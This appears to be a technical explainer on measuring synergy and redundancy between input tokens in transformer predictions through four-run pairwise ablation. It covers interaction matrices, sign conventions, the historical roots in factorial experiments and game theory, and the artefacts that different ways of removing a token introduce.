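# Synergy and redundancy between input tokens in transformer predictions, and how pairwise ablation measures them

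## What it means for two tokens to act together

A language model receives text as tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words. Two tokens interact when their joint effect on the model's prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects. The pair shows synergy if the joint effect is larger than the sum, and redundancy if it is smaller because either token can supply much of what the other supplies. To measure this difference by pairwise ablation, an experimenter runs the model with both tokens present, with each one removed in turn, and with both removed, then combines the four outputs into a single number.

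### From text to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. It usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rare word into several.

The transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted mixture of information from other positions to the vector at a given position, and the weights depend on the contents of the vectors. A model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. (A masked model such as BERT instead predicts a hidden token inside the sentence.) Because every layer mixes information between positions in a way that depends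 on the vectors' contents, there is no general reason to expect the joint effect of two tokens on the prediction to equal the sum of their separate effects.

The raw prediction consists of one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, here about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. It is never above zero. Equal changes in log-probability multiply the probability by equal factors, so a fall of 0.69 halves the probability, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

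To study a prediction, the experimenter picks one number from the model's output, called the output score and written *f*. This might be the log-probability of a particular next token or, in a classifier (a model that sorts texts into classes), the logit of one class. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the class logit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of methods for crediting a prediction to parts of its input.

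Ablating a token means removing its information from the input and running the model again. The resulting fall in the output score is the token's single drop. The experimenter can delete the token, which shifts every later token one place forward, or replace it with something else. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, used the padding token, which normally just brings short texts up to a common length. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post on attributing a model's behaviour to interactions, use resample ablation, which substitutes values from other inputs and averages the results. A single drop is therefore always relative to a particular replacement, and a different replacement can give a different drop.

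### Where one token at a time misleads

Consider a classifier that judges whether a sentence is in French, an example from MacLeod and colleagues. Replace one word of a long French sentence with a word from an English one, and the classifier still labels the sentence French with very high probability. Put the word back and try the next, and so on to the end. Every single drop is close to zero, which taken at face value means that no word matters to the verdict. Yet replacing all the words at once overturns it. The words are redundant: the sentence contains far more evidence of its language than the classifier needs. (In a long sentence even ablating two words at a time would reveal little, since the remaining words still settle the matter.)

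Idioms produce the opposite error. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the 2024 work, cites "break a leg", which wishes a performer luck, as a phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words. Suppose that a model processes a backstage scene containing the phrase, and that the output score is the log-probability of a reply of thanks. Ablating either "break" or "leg" removes the good-luck reading, so each single drop is about as large as the joint drop, the fall after ablating both. Adding the single drops therefore counts the same loss twice. An experimenter who measured only the single drops could not distinguish this sentence from one with two independent cues of equal strength.

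Two words can often appear together without being an idiom in this sense. Singhvi and colleagues contrast "near miss", in which both words keep their ordinary meaning (the event was nearly a miss), with "close call", in which the meanings of both words depend on the phrase. They found stronger interactions in GPT-2 and BERT within phrases like "close call".

Real cases are rarely as pure as the French sentence or the idiom. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) tested a small sentiment classifier by appending words to openings such as "this movie is" and recording the change in the logit for positive sentiment. Its method, which differs from the pair score, found strong redundancy in "horribly bad", where both words lower the score. In "really bad", the effect came mostly from "bad" alone. "Not bad" showed strong synergy, because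 the negation exists only when both words are present. It also showed some redundancy, because the classifier associated each word with negative sentiment. A pair can therefore be both synergistic and redundant, and a single signed number cannot show the two separately.

Even when training data makes two tokens meaningful only in combination, each can still affect the prediction by itself. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that assign intents to utterances, includes an experiment with five invented tokens planted in Portuguese training data. One token determined an intent alone, two interchangeable tokens determined another, and the last two determined a third intent only in combination. The joint term for the last pair was about 17 in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence). Each token in that pair still moved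 the log-odds by a median of 2.4 by itself, although the training labels gave it no meaning of its own.

### Additive, superadditive, subadditive

All these cases can be measured from the same baseline, the output score with both tokens ablated. Restoring each token alone gives two changes in the score. If the score with both tokens present equals the baseline plus those two changes, the pair is additive. The pair is superadditive if the score is higher than that sum and subadditive if it is lower.

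The two words of an idiom are an example of superadditivity because neither has much effect alone, but together they restore the idiomatic meaning. The words of a text that contains only two French words are an example of subadditivity because either one moves the score most of the way to the model's prediction, so the other adds little.

"Superadditive" and "subadditive" describe the effect of adding tokens, so the inequality reverses when tokens are removed. The single drops sum to more than the joint drop for the idiom, and to less, often far less, for the redundant words. The gap between the sum and the joint effect is the same size whether tokens are added or removed, because both calculations use the same four scores.

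The terms "superadditive" and "subadditive" also give only the sign of the difference between the actual score and the additive expectation. Suppose that "horribly" and "bad" each lower a positivity score by 3 when added alone, but lower it by 4 in total when added together (invented numbers). The additive expectation is a fall of 6, so the actual score is 2 points higher than expected and the pair is superadditive. But the words are redundant, because their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Synergy and redundancy are relative to the direction in which the two tokens jointly move the output, so synergy is superadditive when they raise it and subadditive when they lower it, and redundancy is the reverse.

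### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of the idea's three sources is the statistics of field experiments. In 1923, Ronald Fisher and Winifred Mackenzie analysed how different varieties of potato responded to manure. According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, their paper contained the first published analysis-of-variance table, which breaks down the variation in yields by cause. Alongside the separate effects of variety and manure, the table included their interaction, which measures whether manure helps some varieties more than others. Fisher and Mackenzie also tried a model in which the effects multiply. Effects that multiply on one scale add on a logarithmic scale, so an interaction can appear or vanish with the choice of scale.

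Advice at the time was against studying factors in combination. In 1926 Sir John Russell, the director of Rothamsted, wrote that an experiment should address only one question at a time. Fisher argued the opposite that same year, and Speed judges that Fisher's view has clearly prevailed in applied science and technology. Fisher promoted the factorial experiment, which includes all combinations of the factors and so shows how a change in one alters the response to the others, as *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937) explains. Single-token ablation follows Russell's rule by testing one token at a time, while pairwise ablation is the smallest kind of factorial experiment, with two tokens as the factors and "present" and "ablated" as the levels.

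A similar quantity appears in cooperative game theory, in the problem of dividing a joint gain fairly. A game assigns a worth to every coalition, or group of players. In 1959 John Harsanyi defined a coalition's dividend as its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. If one player alone earns 3, another alone earns 4, and the two together earn 10, the pair's dividend is 3. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing the total that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, splits each dividend equally among the coalition's members, so here the players receive 4.5 and 5.5.

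If the tokens are the players and the output score is the worth, a pair's dividend measures how the two tokens interact when every other token is absent. The calculation has to include the score with no tokens present, because that score may not be zero. Experimenters usually also want to know how the pair interacts when other tokens are present. An interaction index measures this by averaging the pair's interaction over many coalitions of the other tokens. Singhvi and colleagues trace methods for quantifying interactions from a 1972 paper by Guillermo Owen to several from 2023.

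In the late 1990s Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived a family of interaction indices from three requirements. Linearity means that the index of a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of their indices. Under the dummy requirement, a player who adds the same amount to every coalition interacts with nobody. Symmetry means that the index doesn't depend on how the players are labeled. With further recursive requirements, which tie a group's index to those of smaller groups, their indices extend the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, another rule for crediting players.

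The third source is information theory. McGill (1954), in *Multivariate information transmission*, developed a way to measure association among several variables. Interaction information comes from this work and is the information that two variables jointly give about a third, minus what each gives alone. Jakulin and Bratko, in *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, interpret a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. In their example of redundancy, rain and lightning tend to occur together, but for someone who already knows there is a storm, learning that it is raining adds no information about whether there is lightning. Their example of synergy is the exclusive or, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are random, either one alone gives no information about the output, but the two together determine it.

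The terms "synergy" and "redundancy" for token interactions come mainly from information theory, while pairwise ablation comes from factorial experiments and cooperative games. McGill pointed out relations between his measure, interaction information, and the analysis of variance. But interaction information describes a probability distribution over many cases, while pairwise ablation describes one model's output on one input, so a result about the first does not necessarily hold for the second.

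### Why interpretability researchers measure interactions

Much interpretability research begins by asking which inputs mattered to a model's output. MacLeod and colleagues point out that any function of several inputs can be split into an average, a contribution from each input, a term for each pair, and further terms for larger groups. An analysis that stops at single inputs treats the remaining terms as zero. This is correct for a purely linear function, but for a transformer it has to be tested. It fails badly for the French sentence, where a search for a single responsible token would find none.

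One test for interaction that takes little compute is to ablate a whole group of components together and compare the resulting drop with the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone. The same test works for tokens. A mismatch proves that some members of the group interact, but not which ones. A match is weaker evidence that none do, because positive and negative interactions may have cancelled out. Finding out which tokens interact requires testing smaller sets, and a pair is the smallest set in which interaction is possible.

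MacLeod and colleagues are motivated partly by safety. Suppose developers have attributed a model's behaviour to its inputs on data they supervised thoroughly, and the attributions shift a little once the model is in use. A new interaction between inputs would be a qualitative change, and might be a better warning of unsafe behaviour than a somewhat larger or smaller contribution from one input. MacLeod and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research but report no test of it.

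*Confidence Is Not a Promise* argues that knowing whether the evidence is redundant, rests on one word, or rests on two words together also helps people who rely on a model's decision, because it tells them what kind of change could overturn it. For example, if a voice assistant mishears one word of a request, the decision stays the same when the evidence is redundant, but the error can reverse a decision that depended on that word in combination with another.

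## The four-run measurement and the interaction matrix

Comparing the joint effect of two tokens with their separate effects takes four runs of the model and one line of arithmetic. Let f(x) be the output score on the intact input, f(x∖i) the score with token i ablated, f(x∖j) the score with token j ablated, and f(x∖ij) the score with both ablated. The pair score is

Δij = f(x) − f(x∖i) − f(x∖j) + f(x∖ij)

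All the other tokens stay in place in all four runs.

### Three ways to write the pair score

In *Derivative of functions over lattices*, Grabisch and Labreuche (2007) reach this formula by starting from two criteria in a decision that do not interact. Satisfying both is then worth the sum of what each is worth alone, and the interaction is the difference from that sum. When this reading is applied to tokens, the last term in the formula is the baseline for the other scores.

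The formula can also start from the intact input. The single drops are f(x) − f(x∖i) and f(x) − f(x∖j), and the joint drop is f(x) − f(x∖ij). Adding the single drops and subtracting the joint drop leaves exactly the four terms above, so

Δij = single drop of i + single drop of j − joint drop

Suppose the output score is a log-probability and the four runs give these invented values: −0.5 with both tokens, −1.5 without i, −1.2 without j, and −1.8 without either. The single drops are 1.0 and 0.7 and the joint drop is 1.3, so the pair score is 1.0 + 0.7 − 1.3 = 0.4.

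A third grouping of the same terms compares the effect of one token with and without the other. In the example, ablating i lowers the score by 1.0 when j is present but by only 0.6 when j is absent, and the difference is again 0.4. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) defines the pair score this way, as a discrete second derivative. The first derivative with respect to i is the change in the score when i is added to the input, and the second derivative is how much that change itself changes when j is added too. A positive value means that the presence of i increases j's contribution. The order of the two steps doesn't matter, so Δij always equals Δji.

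The score can be written exactly in terms of a second derivative. For f(x, y) = xy, the worked example used by MacLeod and colleagues, with fixed fills x′ and y′, the score is xy − x′y − xy′ + x′y′ = (x − x′)(y − y′). This is the product of the two changes, multiplied by the mixed second derivative of xy, which is 1. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for the internal components of a transformer, where the four-term interaction equals the second derivative in the directions of the two changes, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The same argument works for tokens if each fill is a vector that replaces the token's own vector.

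If the output is a linear function of the two vectors, the pair score is therefore zero whatever the fill. A zero score doesn't prove that the function is linear, because positive and negative curvature can also cancel in the average. The score's upper limit is proportional to the size of each change, so a fill that closely resembles the original token can produce a small score even in a strongly nonlinear model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues saw this dependence in GPT-2 small, where the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved the output of an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) from its intact value towards its replacement value.

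### AND, OR and additive pairs

Three idealised pairs show how the sign works. In an AND pair, the score is 1 only if both tokens are present. In an OR pair, the score is 1 if either token is present. In an additive pair, each token contributes 0.5 regardless of the other.

| Pair | Both present | i ablated | j ablated | Both ablated | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Δij |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
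| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The joint drop is 1 in every row, so an experimenter who ablated only the whole pair could not tell the three apart. Grabisch and Labreuche call the criteria in the AND case complementary and those in the OR case substitutive. For tokens that jointly raise the output score, these correspond to synergy and redundancy. (For tokens that jointly lower it, the signs swap, as with "horribly" and "bad".)

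Papers use different terms for negative scores. *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026), which builds the same four-term score into a model's attention mechanism, calls interactions between tokens synergistic or antagonistic. An OR pair gets a negative score because the second token adds nothing to the first. Both tokens support the same prediction, so "antagonistic" wrongly suggests that they work against each other.

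### When the damage exceeds the sum

If ablating both tokens lowers the score by more than the two single drops combined, Δij is negative, which indicates redundancy if the tokens support the prediction. Many people first take this for synergy, because the double ablation does more harm than the single ones combined. The OR row of the table is an example of redundancy. Each single drop is zero because the remaining token is sufficient, and the score drops only when both are ablated.

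*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives a clear example with attention heads in place of tokens. GPT-2 small reads a sentence that contains two names, one of them repeated, and should continue with the other name. The output score is the margin between the logits of the two names, which is 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating the three heads mainly responsible for the prediction lowers the margin by only 0.28, because backup heads take over. Ablating all eleven heads, the three plus their backups, lowers it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the single-head drops (0.67), and the excess comes from redundancy. For a random set of the same number of heads, the drops were approximately additive.

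*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) interprets the inequality in the opposite way, labeling a joint effect synergistic when it is larger than the sum of the single effects. The paper studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated internal features in groups of three and divided the joint effect by the sum of the single effects. The ratio averaged 0.59 for triplets and 0.74 for pairs, and only 7 of 5,000 cases were synergistic. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and contains no logic gates that need several of these features at once.

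That conclusion doesn't follow, because AND gates produce ratios below 1. An AND pair has a joint drop of 1 and single drops that sum to 2, so its ratio is 0.5. An AND of three features has a ratio of one third, so the ratio falls as the group grows, as Kendiukhov's ratios do. An OR pair has single drops of zero, so its ratio is infinite. A chain of features could plausibly produce ratios below 1 in Geneformer. Each triplet took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, and if an earlier feature feeds a later one, ablating either breaks the same chain. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. They paired heads that supply positional information with heads that rely on it, and in all 36 pairs each head mattered less once the other was gone. The ratios therefore cannot rule out AND gates in Geneformer, but they don't prove that it contains any, since they compare absolute,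 standardised effects on many internal features rather than four runs of one output score.

Even papers that interpret their results correctly may use the opposite sign. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use both conventions. Their interaction between one component and the rest of the model has the same sign as the pair score, but their "cross-interaction" between two components is the joint drop minus the single drops, which is −Δij. For one backup head, the drop from ablating it grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were ablated. They report this as +0.26, whereas the pair score would be −0.26.

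*Perturbation Probing* (2026) likewise writes the interaction between two neurons as the joint effect minus the two single effects. This equals −Δij if "effect" means the fall in the score, but +Δij if it means the score after ablation minus the score before. Using a loss, such as the negative log-probability, as the score also reverses every sign. The safest way to check the sign of any published formula is to substitute the four outputs of an AND pair and see whether the result is +1 or −1.

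### Filling the matrix

One pair score says little about a whole prediction, so experimenters usually compute the score for every pair and arrange the results in an interaction matrix. For an input of n tokens, the procedure is:

1. Fix the input, the prediction to explain (for example, that the next token is "Paris"), the output score and the fill.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record f(x).
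3. Ablate each token by itself, run the model, and record the n scores.
4. Ablate each pair of tokens, run the model, and record the n(n−1)/2 scores.
5. For each pair, combine the four relevant scores into Δij, and enter the result in row i, column j and again in row j, column i.

Measuring every pair among n tokens takes 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 runs. For 50 tokens, that is 1 intact run, 50 single ablations and 1,225 double ablations, or 1,276 runs. All pairs share the intact run, and the 49 pairs that include a given token share its single ablation. Doing all four runs separately for each pair would take 4,900.

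The diagonal of the matrix can hold the single drops. Ablating a token twice is the same as ablating it once, so setting j = i in the formula gives f(x) − f(x∖i) − f(x∖i) + f(x∖i), which is the single drop of i. This agrees with a remark by Tsai and colleagues that a feature's interaction with itself can be identified with the feature alone. With the diagonal filled in this way, a reader can recover all 1,276 outputs from the matrix and the intact score f(x), because the joint drop of any pair is the sum of its two diagonal entries minus its off-diagonal entry. However, single drops are often much larger than pair scores, and on a shared colour scale they can make the rest of the matrix look blank. Leaving the diagonal empty avoids this, but the single drops then need to be reported elsewhere.

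Each matrix describes one input and one predicted token. Row 7 represents the token at position 7, which differs from text to text, so researchers can average token matrices over many prompts only if the prompts share a template in which each position has the same role. Matrices of attention heads don't have this restriction, because the same heads exist in every run of the model.

A pair score depends on the predicted token, because a pair that strongly supports one continuation may have no effect on another, or may count against it. In "The capital of France is", the words "capital" and "France" might have a large positive pair score for "Paris" and a score near zero for "a". Every run produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so the same 1,276 runs yield a separate matrix for each possible next token, but changing the input requires a new set of runs.

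### A four-token example

Suppose that an input has four tokens, A, B, C and D, and that the output score follows the rule

f = 2·(A and B) + (C or D)

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The intact score is 3. Ablating A or B alone leaves a score of 1, while ablating C or D alone leaves it at 3. Of the six double ablations, the one that removes C and D leaves 2, and the other five leave 1. That makes 11 runs.

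For A and B, the pair score is 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = +2. For C and D, it is 3 − 3 − 3 + 2 = −1. For A and C it is 3 − 1 − 3 + 1 = 0, and the other three mixed pairs also come to zero. The matrix, with single drops on the diagonal, is:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Single-token ablation would give only the diagonal, where C and D each have zero importance, yet deleting both would lower the score by a third. The diagonal also overstates the importance of A and B. The four single-token drops add up to 4, but ablating every token lowers the score by only 3.

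Rewriting the rule as a polynomial shows where the matrix entries come from. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use the fact that a function of features that are either on or off can be written as a sum of products, each with its own coefficient. With a, b, c and d equal to 1 for a token that is present and 0 for one that is ablated, the rule becomes

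f = 2ab + c + d − cd

The last term corrects for double counting when C and D are both present. Now apply the pair score for C and D to each term. The product 2ab has the same value in all four runs, so it enters twice with a plus and twice with a minus and cancels. The term c is 1 only in the intact run and the run without D, which have opposite signs, so it cancels too, as does d. Only −cd survives, because it is nonzero in the intact run alone. The pair score therefore picks out the terms that contain both tokens. In this example those are single products of two tokens, so the matrix entries are just the coefficients +2 and −1. (A product of three or more tokens would also contribute to the score of every pair inside it, as long as the rest of its tokens were present.)

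The Shapley value, which splits each coefficient equally among the tokens in its product, gives A and B 1 each and C and D 0.5 each. These add up to 3, as they should, and C and D no longer look useless. But these values cannot show that C and D are substitutes or that A and B contribute only together. An additive function with the same four contributions would have the same Shapley values, but its interaction matrix would be zero off the diagonal.

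### Scaled and unsigned versions

Raw pair scores are hard to compare across inputs because a score of 0.2 might be large for one prediction and trivial for another. Some experimenters therefore divide the pair score by the intact output. If the output is a positive score such as a probability, the result is the interaction as a fraction of the original prediction. This division works poorly with log-probabilities. They are negative, so dividing by one reverses the sign of the pair score unless the experimenter divides by the absolute value. They are also close to zero when the model is confident, which inflates the result. At a probability of 0.99, the log-probability is about −0.01, and a modest pair score of 0.1 becomes −10.

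Singhvi and colleagues score the model's whole output after softmax, as a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. They compute the interaction for every entry, take the norm of the resulting vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and scale it by dividing by the norm of the intact output. Their formula has the same four terms, but its inputs are averages over many contexts. The result measures how much the pair's interaction changes the whole prediction, rather than the score of one next token chosen in advance.

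A norm is never negative, so it discards the sign of the interaction, and an AND pair and an OR pair of equal strength get the same value. With a vector of probabilities, there is no single sign to preserve anyway. The probabilities in each run sum to 1, so for four plain runs the pair scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary sum to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. If two words have a positive score for one continuation, they must have negative scores for others. The denominator also changes the value, because a prediction with all its probability on one token has a norm of 1, while a prediction spread evenly over 100 tokens has a norm of 0.1. The same absolute interaction therefore gets a value ten times as large in the second case.

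An unsigned score can show where a model departs from adding up its tokens' effects. For example, Singhvi and colleagues found that words in phrases such as "close call" interact more strongly. This shows that the model does not simply add the two words' effects, but the measure cannot distinguish words that create a new meaning together from words that each predict the same continuation.

The same limit applies to matrices of attention heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* plots only the magnitude of its pairwise scores. The main heads and their backups form a visible block, but the plot doesn't show that the block is redundancy. A separate group ablation does, with a drop of 1.30 against an expected 0.67. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) instead estimates synergy and redundancy separately for 45 pairs of heads on the same name-completion task and maps the difference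 between them. One combination of head types averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy, and another averaged 0.000 and 0.226. A map of magnitudes would have shown both as strong interactions, without distinguishing them.

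## How a token is removed

Every pair score is computed from four runs, three of which use an altered input. In those three, the alteration itself affects the output, in addition to the loss of information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this unwanted effect spoofing. A replacement can make the model treat the input as a different one, or give it a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

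Spoofing distorts a pair score only when its damage is not additive. Suppose that, beyond the real loss, spoofing lowers the output score by d(i) when i is ablated, d(j) when j is ablated, and d(ij) when both are. The pair score is the two single drops minus the joint drop, so its error is d(i) + d(j) − d(ij), which is zero if the damage adds up. If one strange token does as much damage as two, say 0.5 in each case, the error is +0.5. If one strange token lowers the score by 0.5 but two together lower it by 2, because they are jointly much stranger than either alone, the error is −1.

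### Deletion

Deleting a token shortens the text, so the drop measures how the prediction would change if the writer had left the word out. If the deletion makes the sentence ungrammatical, that alone can create an interaction. Deleting either "to" or "Paris" from "They flew to Paris yesterday" breaks the sentence, but deleting both leaves the grammatical "They flew yesterday". Only the single drops include the effect of broken grammar, so the pair gets a misleading positive score. In "Some guests left early", deleting either "some" or "guests" leaves a grammatical sentence, but deleting both removes the subject, so the misleading score is negative.

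Removing tokens that are only pieces of words causes a further problem. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that the tokenizer of Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", whereas Qwen3-8B's keeps it whole. Deleting "Element" leaves only "s". Since losing either piece ruins the word, the pair will tend to have a large positive score that mostly reflects how the tokenizer splits words. Qin and colleagues ablate whole words instead, which also lets them compare models with different tokenizers.

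Deletion also moves every later token forward. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, so all the later tokens get new position vectors. If any shift, whether by one place or two, adds 0.3 to the measured effect of a deletion, then every pair in the matrix gets a false +0.3. Many newer models encode the distances between tokens instead, so only distances across the gap change. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) reject deletion in *COFT*, a method for reducing social bias in generated text, because it alters syntax and the pattern of attention. They replace a hidden span of k tokens with k copies of a neutral token, so the other tokens keep their positions.

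### Placeholder tokens

Replacing a token with a placeholder, such as a mask or padding token, keeps its position in the input but hides which token was there. The resulting drop in the model's score measures how much the prediction depends on the word's identity. This method suits BERT well because BERT was trained largely to predict masked tokens. Inputs with a few masks therefore resemble its training data, unlike inputs made up mostly of masks.

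Models that predict the next token usually have no mask token. Qin and colleagues nevertheless describe their procedure, which they apply to 50 open models, as replacing a word with a mask token. They claim that this cancels the word's meaning without out-of-distribution artefacts, which are distortions caused by inputs unlike the training data. They give the example of masking "green" in "He is a green hand", but no measurement to support the claim.

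Their set-up gives reason to doubt the claim. Depending on the model, the "mask" is the token for unknown text, a padding token, a reserved token or, for many of the Qwen models, the end-of-text token. In training, an end-of-text token normally separates unrelated documents, so placing one in the middle of a question is itself a signal. It may weaken the influence of everything before it. A second one would then add little, and this kind of damage produces false positive scores. Reserved tokens rarely or never occur in training text, so their vectors may have stayed close to their random starting values. The claim might hold for some of the 50 models, but it needs to be tested on each one.

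Software normally stops the model from attending to padding tokens. If that block stays on, replacing a token with padding hides the position completely, but if it is off, the model processes the padding token's vector like any other. These are different ablations, so a description of an experiment should specify which one was used.

### Zero and mean embeddings

Instead of replacing the token, an experimenter with access to the model's internals can replace its embedding, the vector that represents it at the input. Common replacements are a vector of zeros and the average of many embeddings. The drop then measures how much the prediction depends on the difference between the token's embedding and its replacement. The average is not necessarily a neutral replacement, because it does not represent a typical word and may be far from every vector the model processed in training.

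In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters in models that answer questions about documents, audio and video. They keep the model's own answer fixed, hide part of the input, and record the fall in the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. In the document task, each question comes with 15 quotes, about ten of them text passages and the rest images. Replacing every token of one random passage with the same mean embedding lowered the average log-probability by 1.70 nats per answer token (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability), whichever passage they chose. Using an equal number of blank tokens instead lowered it by 0.03 nats. A typical answer token therefore kept only about 18% of its probability with the mean embedding and about 97% with blank tokens.

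Most of the quotes are irrelevant to the answer, so nearly all of the 1.70 must come from the fill. Yan and colleagues conclude that such a test "measures the damage of the replacement, not the role of the passage". They did not measure pairs of passages, but by the error formula, every pair would have a false score of about +1.70 if a second mean-filled passage did no further harm. In one of their models, hiding the quote that their method ranked highest did only 0.31 of damage. Mean-filling a single token in a long text would probably do much less damage than mean-filling a passage, which contains dozens of tokens.

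For audio and video, the two fills gave similar results. On one model, hiding the highest-ranked fifth of an audio clip did 0.069 more damage than hiding random seconds of equal length when the fill was silence, and 0.078 more when it was the mean embedding. Both figures are differences from a random baseline with the same fill, so any damage common to the chosen and random seconds cancels out. This makes the agreement weaker evidence that the choice of fill matters little.

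Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, uses optimisation to search for the least damaging constant, the single vector that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's, on average over a set of inputs. Because the vector is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one. Zero, mean and randomly resampled values don't depend on the input either, so any damage they do beyond that of the optimal constant must be spoofing.

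They tested this on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the increase in loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the increase with zeros, 33.0% of the increase with means, and 17.7% of the increase with values resampled from other inputs. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the increase that the older methods measured. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every position separately), and the percentages may be quite different for input tokens or larger models.

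Optimal ablation is also hard to apply to pairs, because constants chosen for single ablations may fit badly when both tokens are removed. Choosing new constants for the joint ablation avoids this, but the single and joint drops are then measured with different replacements, so even an additive model can get a nonzero pair score.

### Blocking attention to a position

The experimenter can also leave the token in place and block attention to it. In each attention operation, the experimenter sets the token's weight to zero and scales up the other weights so that they still sum to 1. The text keeps its length and needs no replacement token. The block has to apply to all later positions in all layers, because otherwise the token's information can still reach the prediction through other positions. Blocking attention from the last position alone tests only whether the prediction draws on the token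 directly.

Scaling up the other weights can produce an interaction between two tokens that contribute nothing. Suppose that tokens i and j each receive a weight of 0.4 in an attention head but add nothing to its output, and that a third token receives the remaining 0.2 and has a value of 1, so the output equals the third token's weight. The output is 0.2 with nothing blocked, about 0.33 (0.2/0.6) with either i or j blocked, and 1 with both blocked. The pair score is 0.2 − 0.33 − 0.33 + 1, or about +0.53. The head does behave this way when those positions are blocked, but the interaction is unrelated to what the two tokens mean.

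The first token is the extreme case because many transformers direct a large share of their attention to it, whatever it is. This apparently happens because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant to it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Blocking it shifts that weight to the other tokens in many heads at once, a replacement may not attract the same attention, and deleting it makes the second token the sink. The effects of all other tokens may then change, which fills the first row and column of the matrix with large scores. Some tokenizers put a special start token before the text, and leaving it in place in all four runs avoids most of the problem. Without a start token, scores that involve the first word are especially suspect.

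### Missingness bias and a correction for it

One can also try to correct the output instead of looking for a better fill. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies missingness bias, a systematic distortion of predictions on ablated inputs. In its leading example, an image classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible.

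They measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model picks each class on ablated inputs and how often it does so on intact ones. The divergence is zero if the two sets of frequencies match. This measure also includes legitimate changes. A model with no information about its input would do best to pick the most common class every time, so removing real evidence can also shift the frequencies.

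Their correction, MCal, replaces the logit vector z with Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and the vector b so that corrected predictions on ablated inputs match the model's predictions on the intact ones. The fitting problem is convex, so any minimum that training reaches is global. For text, Sridhar and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions and replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of ablated words, which reduced the bias more than a single correction for all fractions.

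MCal was designed for importance scores of single features. If it is applied to a pair score based on logits, with the same W and b in all four runs, b cancels because it is added twice and subtracted twice. W only rescales the pair scores of the different classes and mixes them with one another, so it can't separate false interactions from real ones. If MCal instead uses separate corrections for zero, one and two ablated tokens, and W leaves the logits unchanged, the corrections add b₀ − 2b₁ + b₂ to the score of every pair. This could remove an error that all pairs share, such as the one that arises when the first strange token does all the damage, but not an error specific to one pair, such as one caused by a broken sentence.

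Using MCal on token pairs would also require changes. Sridhar and colleagues fitted corrections at 10% steps in the share of the input ablated, and they apply the nearest one. In a 50-token text, one or two ablated tokens are only 2% or 4% of the input, so both round to zero. W would also have 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though Sridhar and colleagues suggest keeping only its diagonal when there are many classes.

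### Resampling words

The experimenter can also replace the token with other real words, one at a time, and average the outputs. This keeps the inputs closer to ordinary text. The drop from the original output to this average measures how much the prediction depends on the original word rather than another that could have appeared there, so it varies with the choice of replacements.

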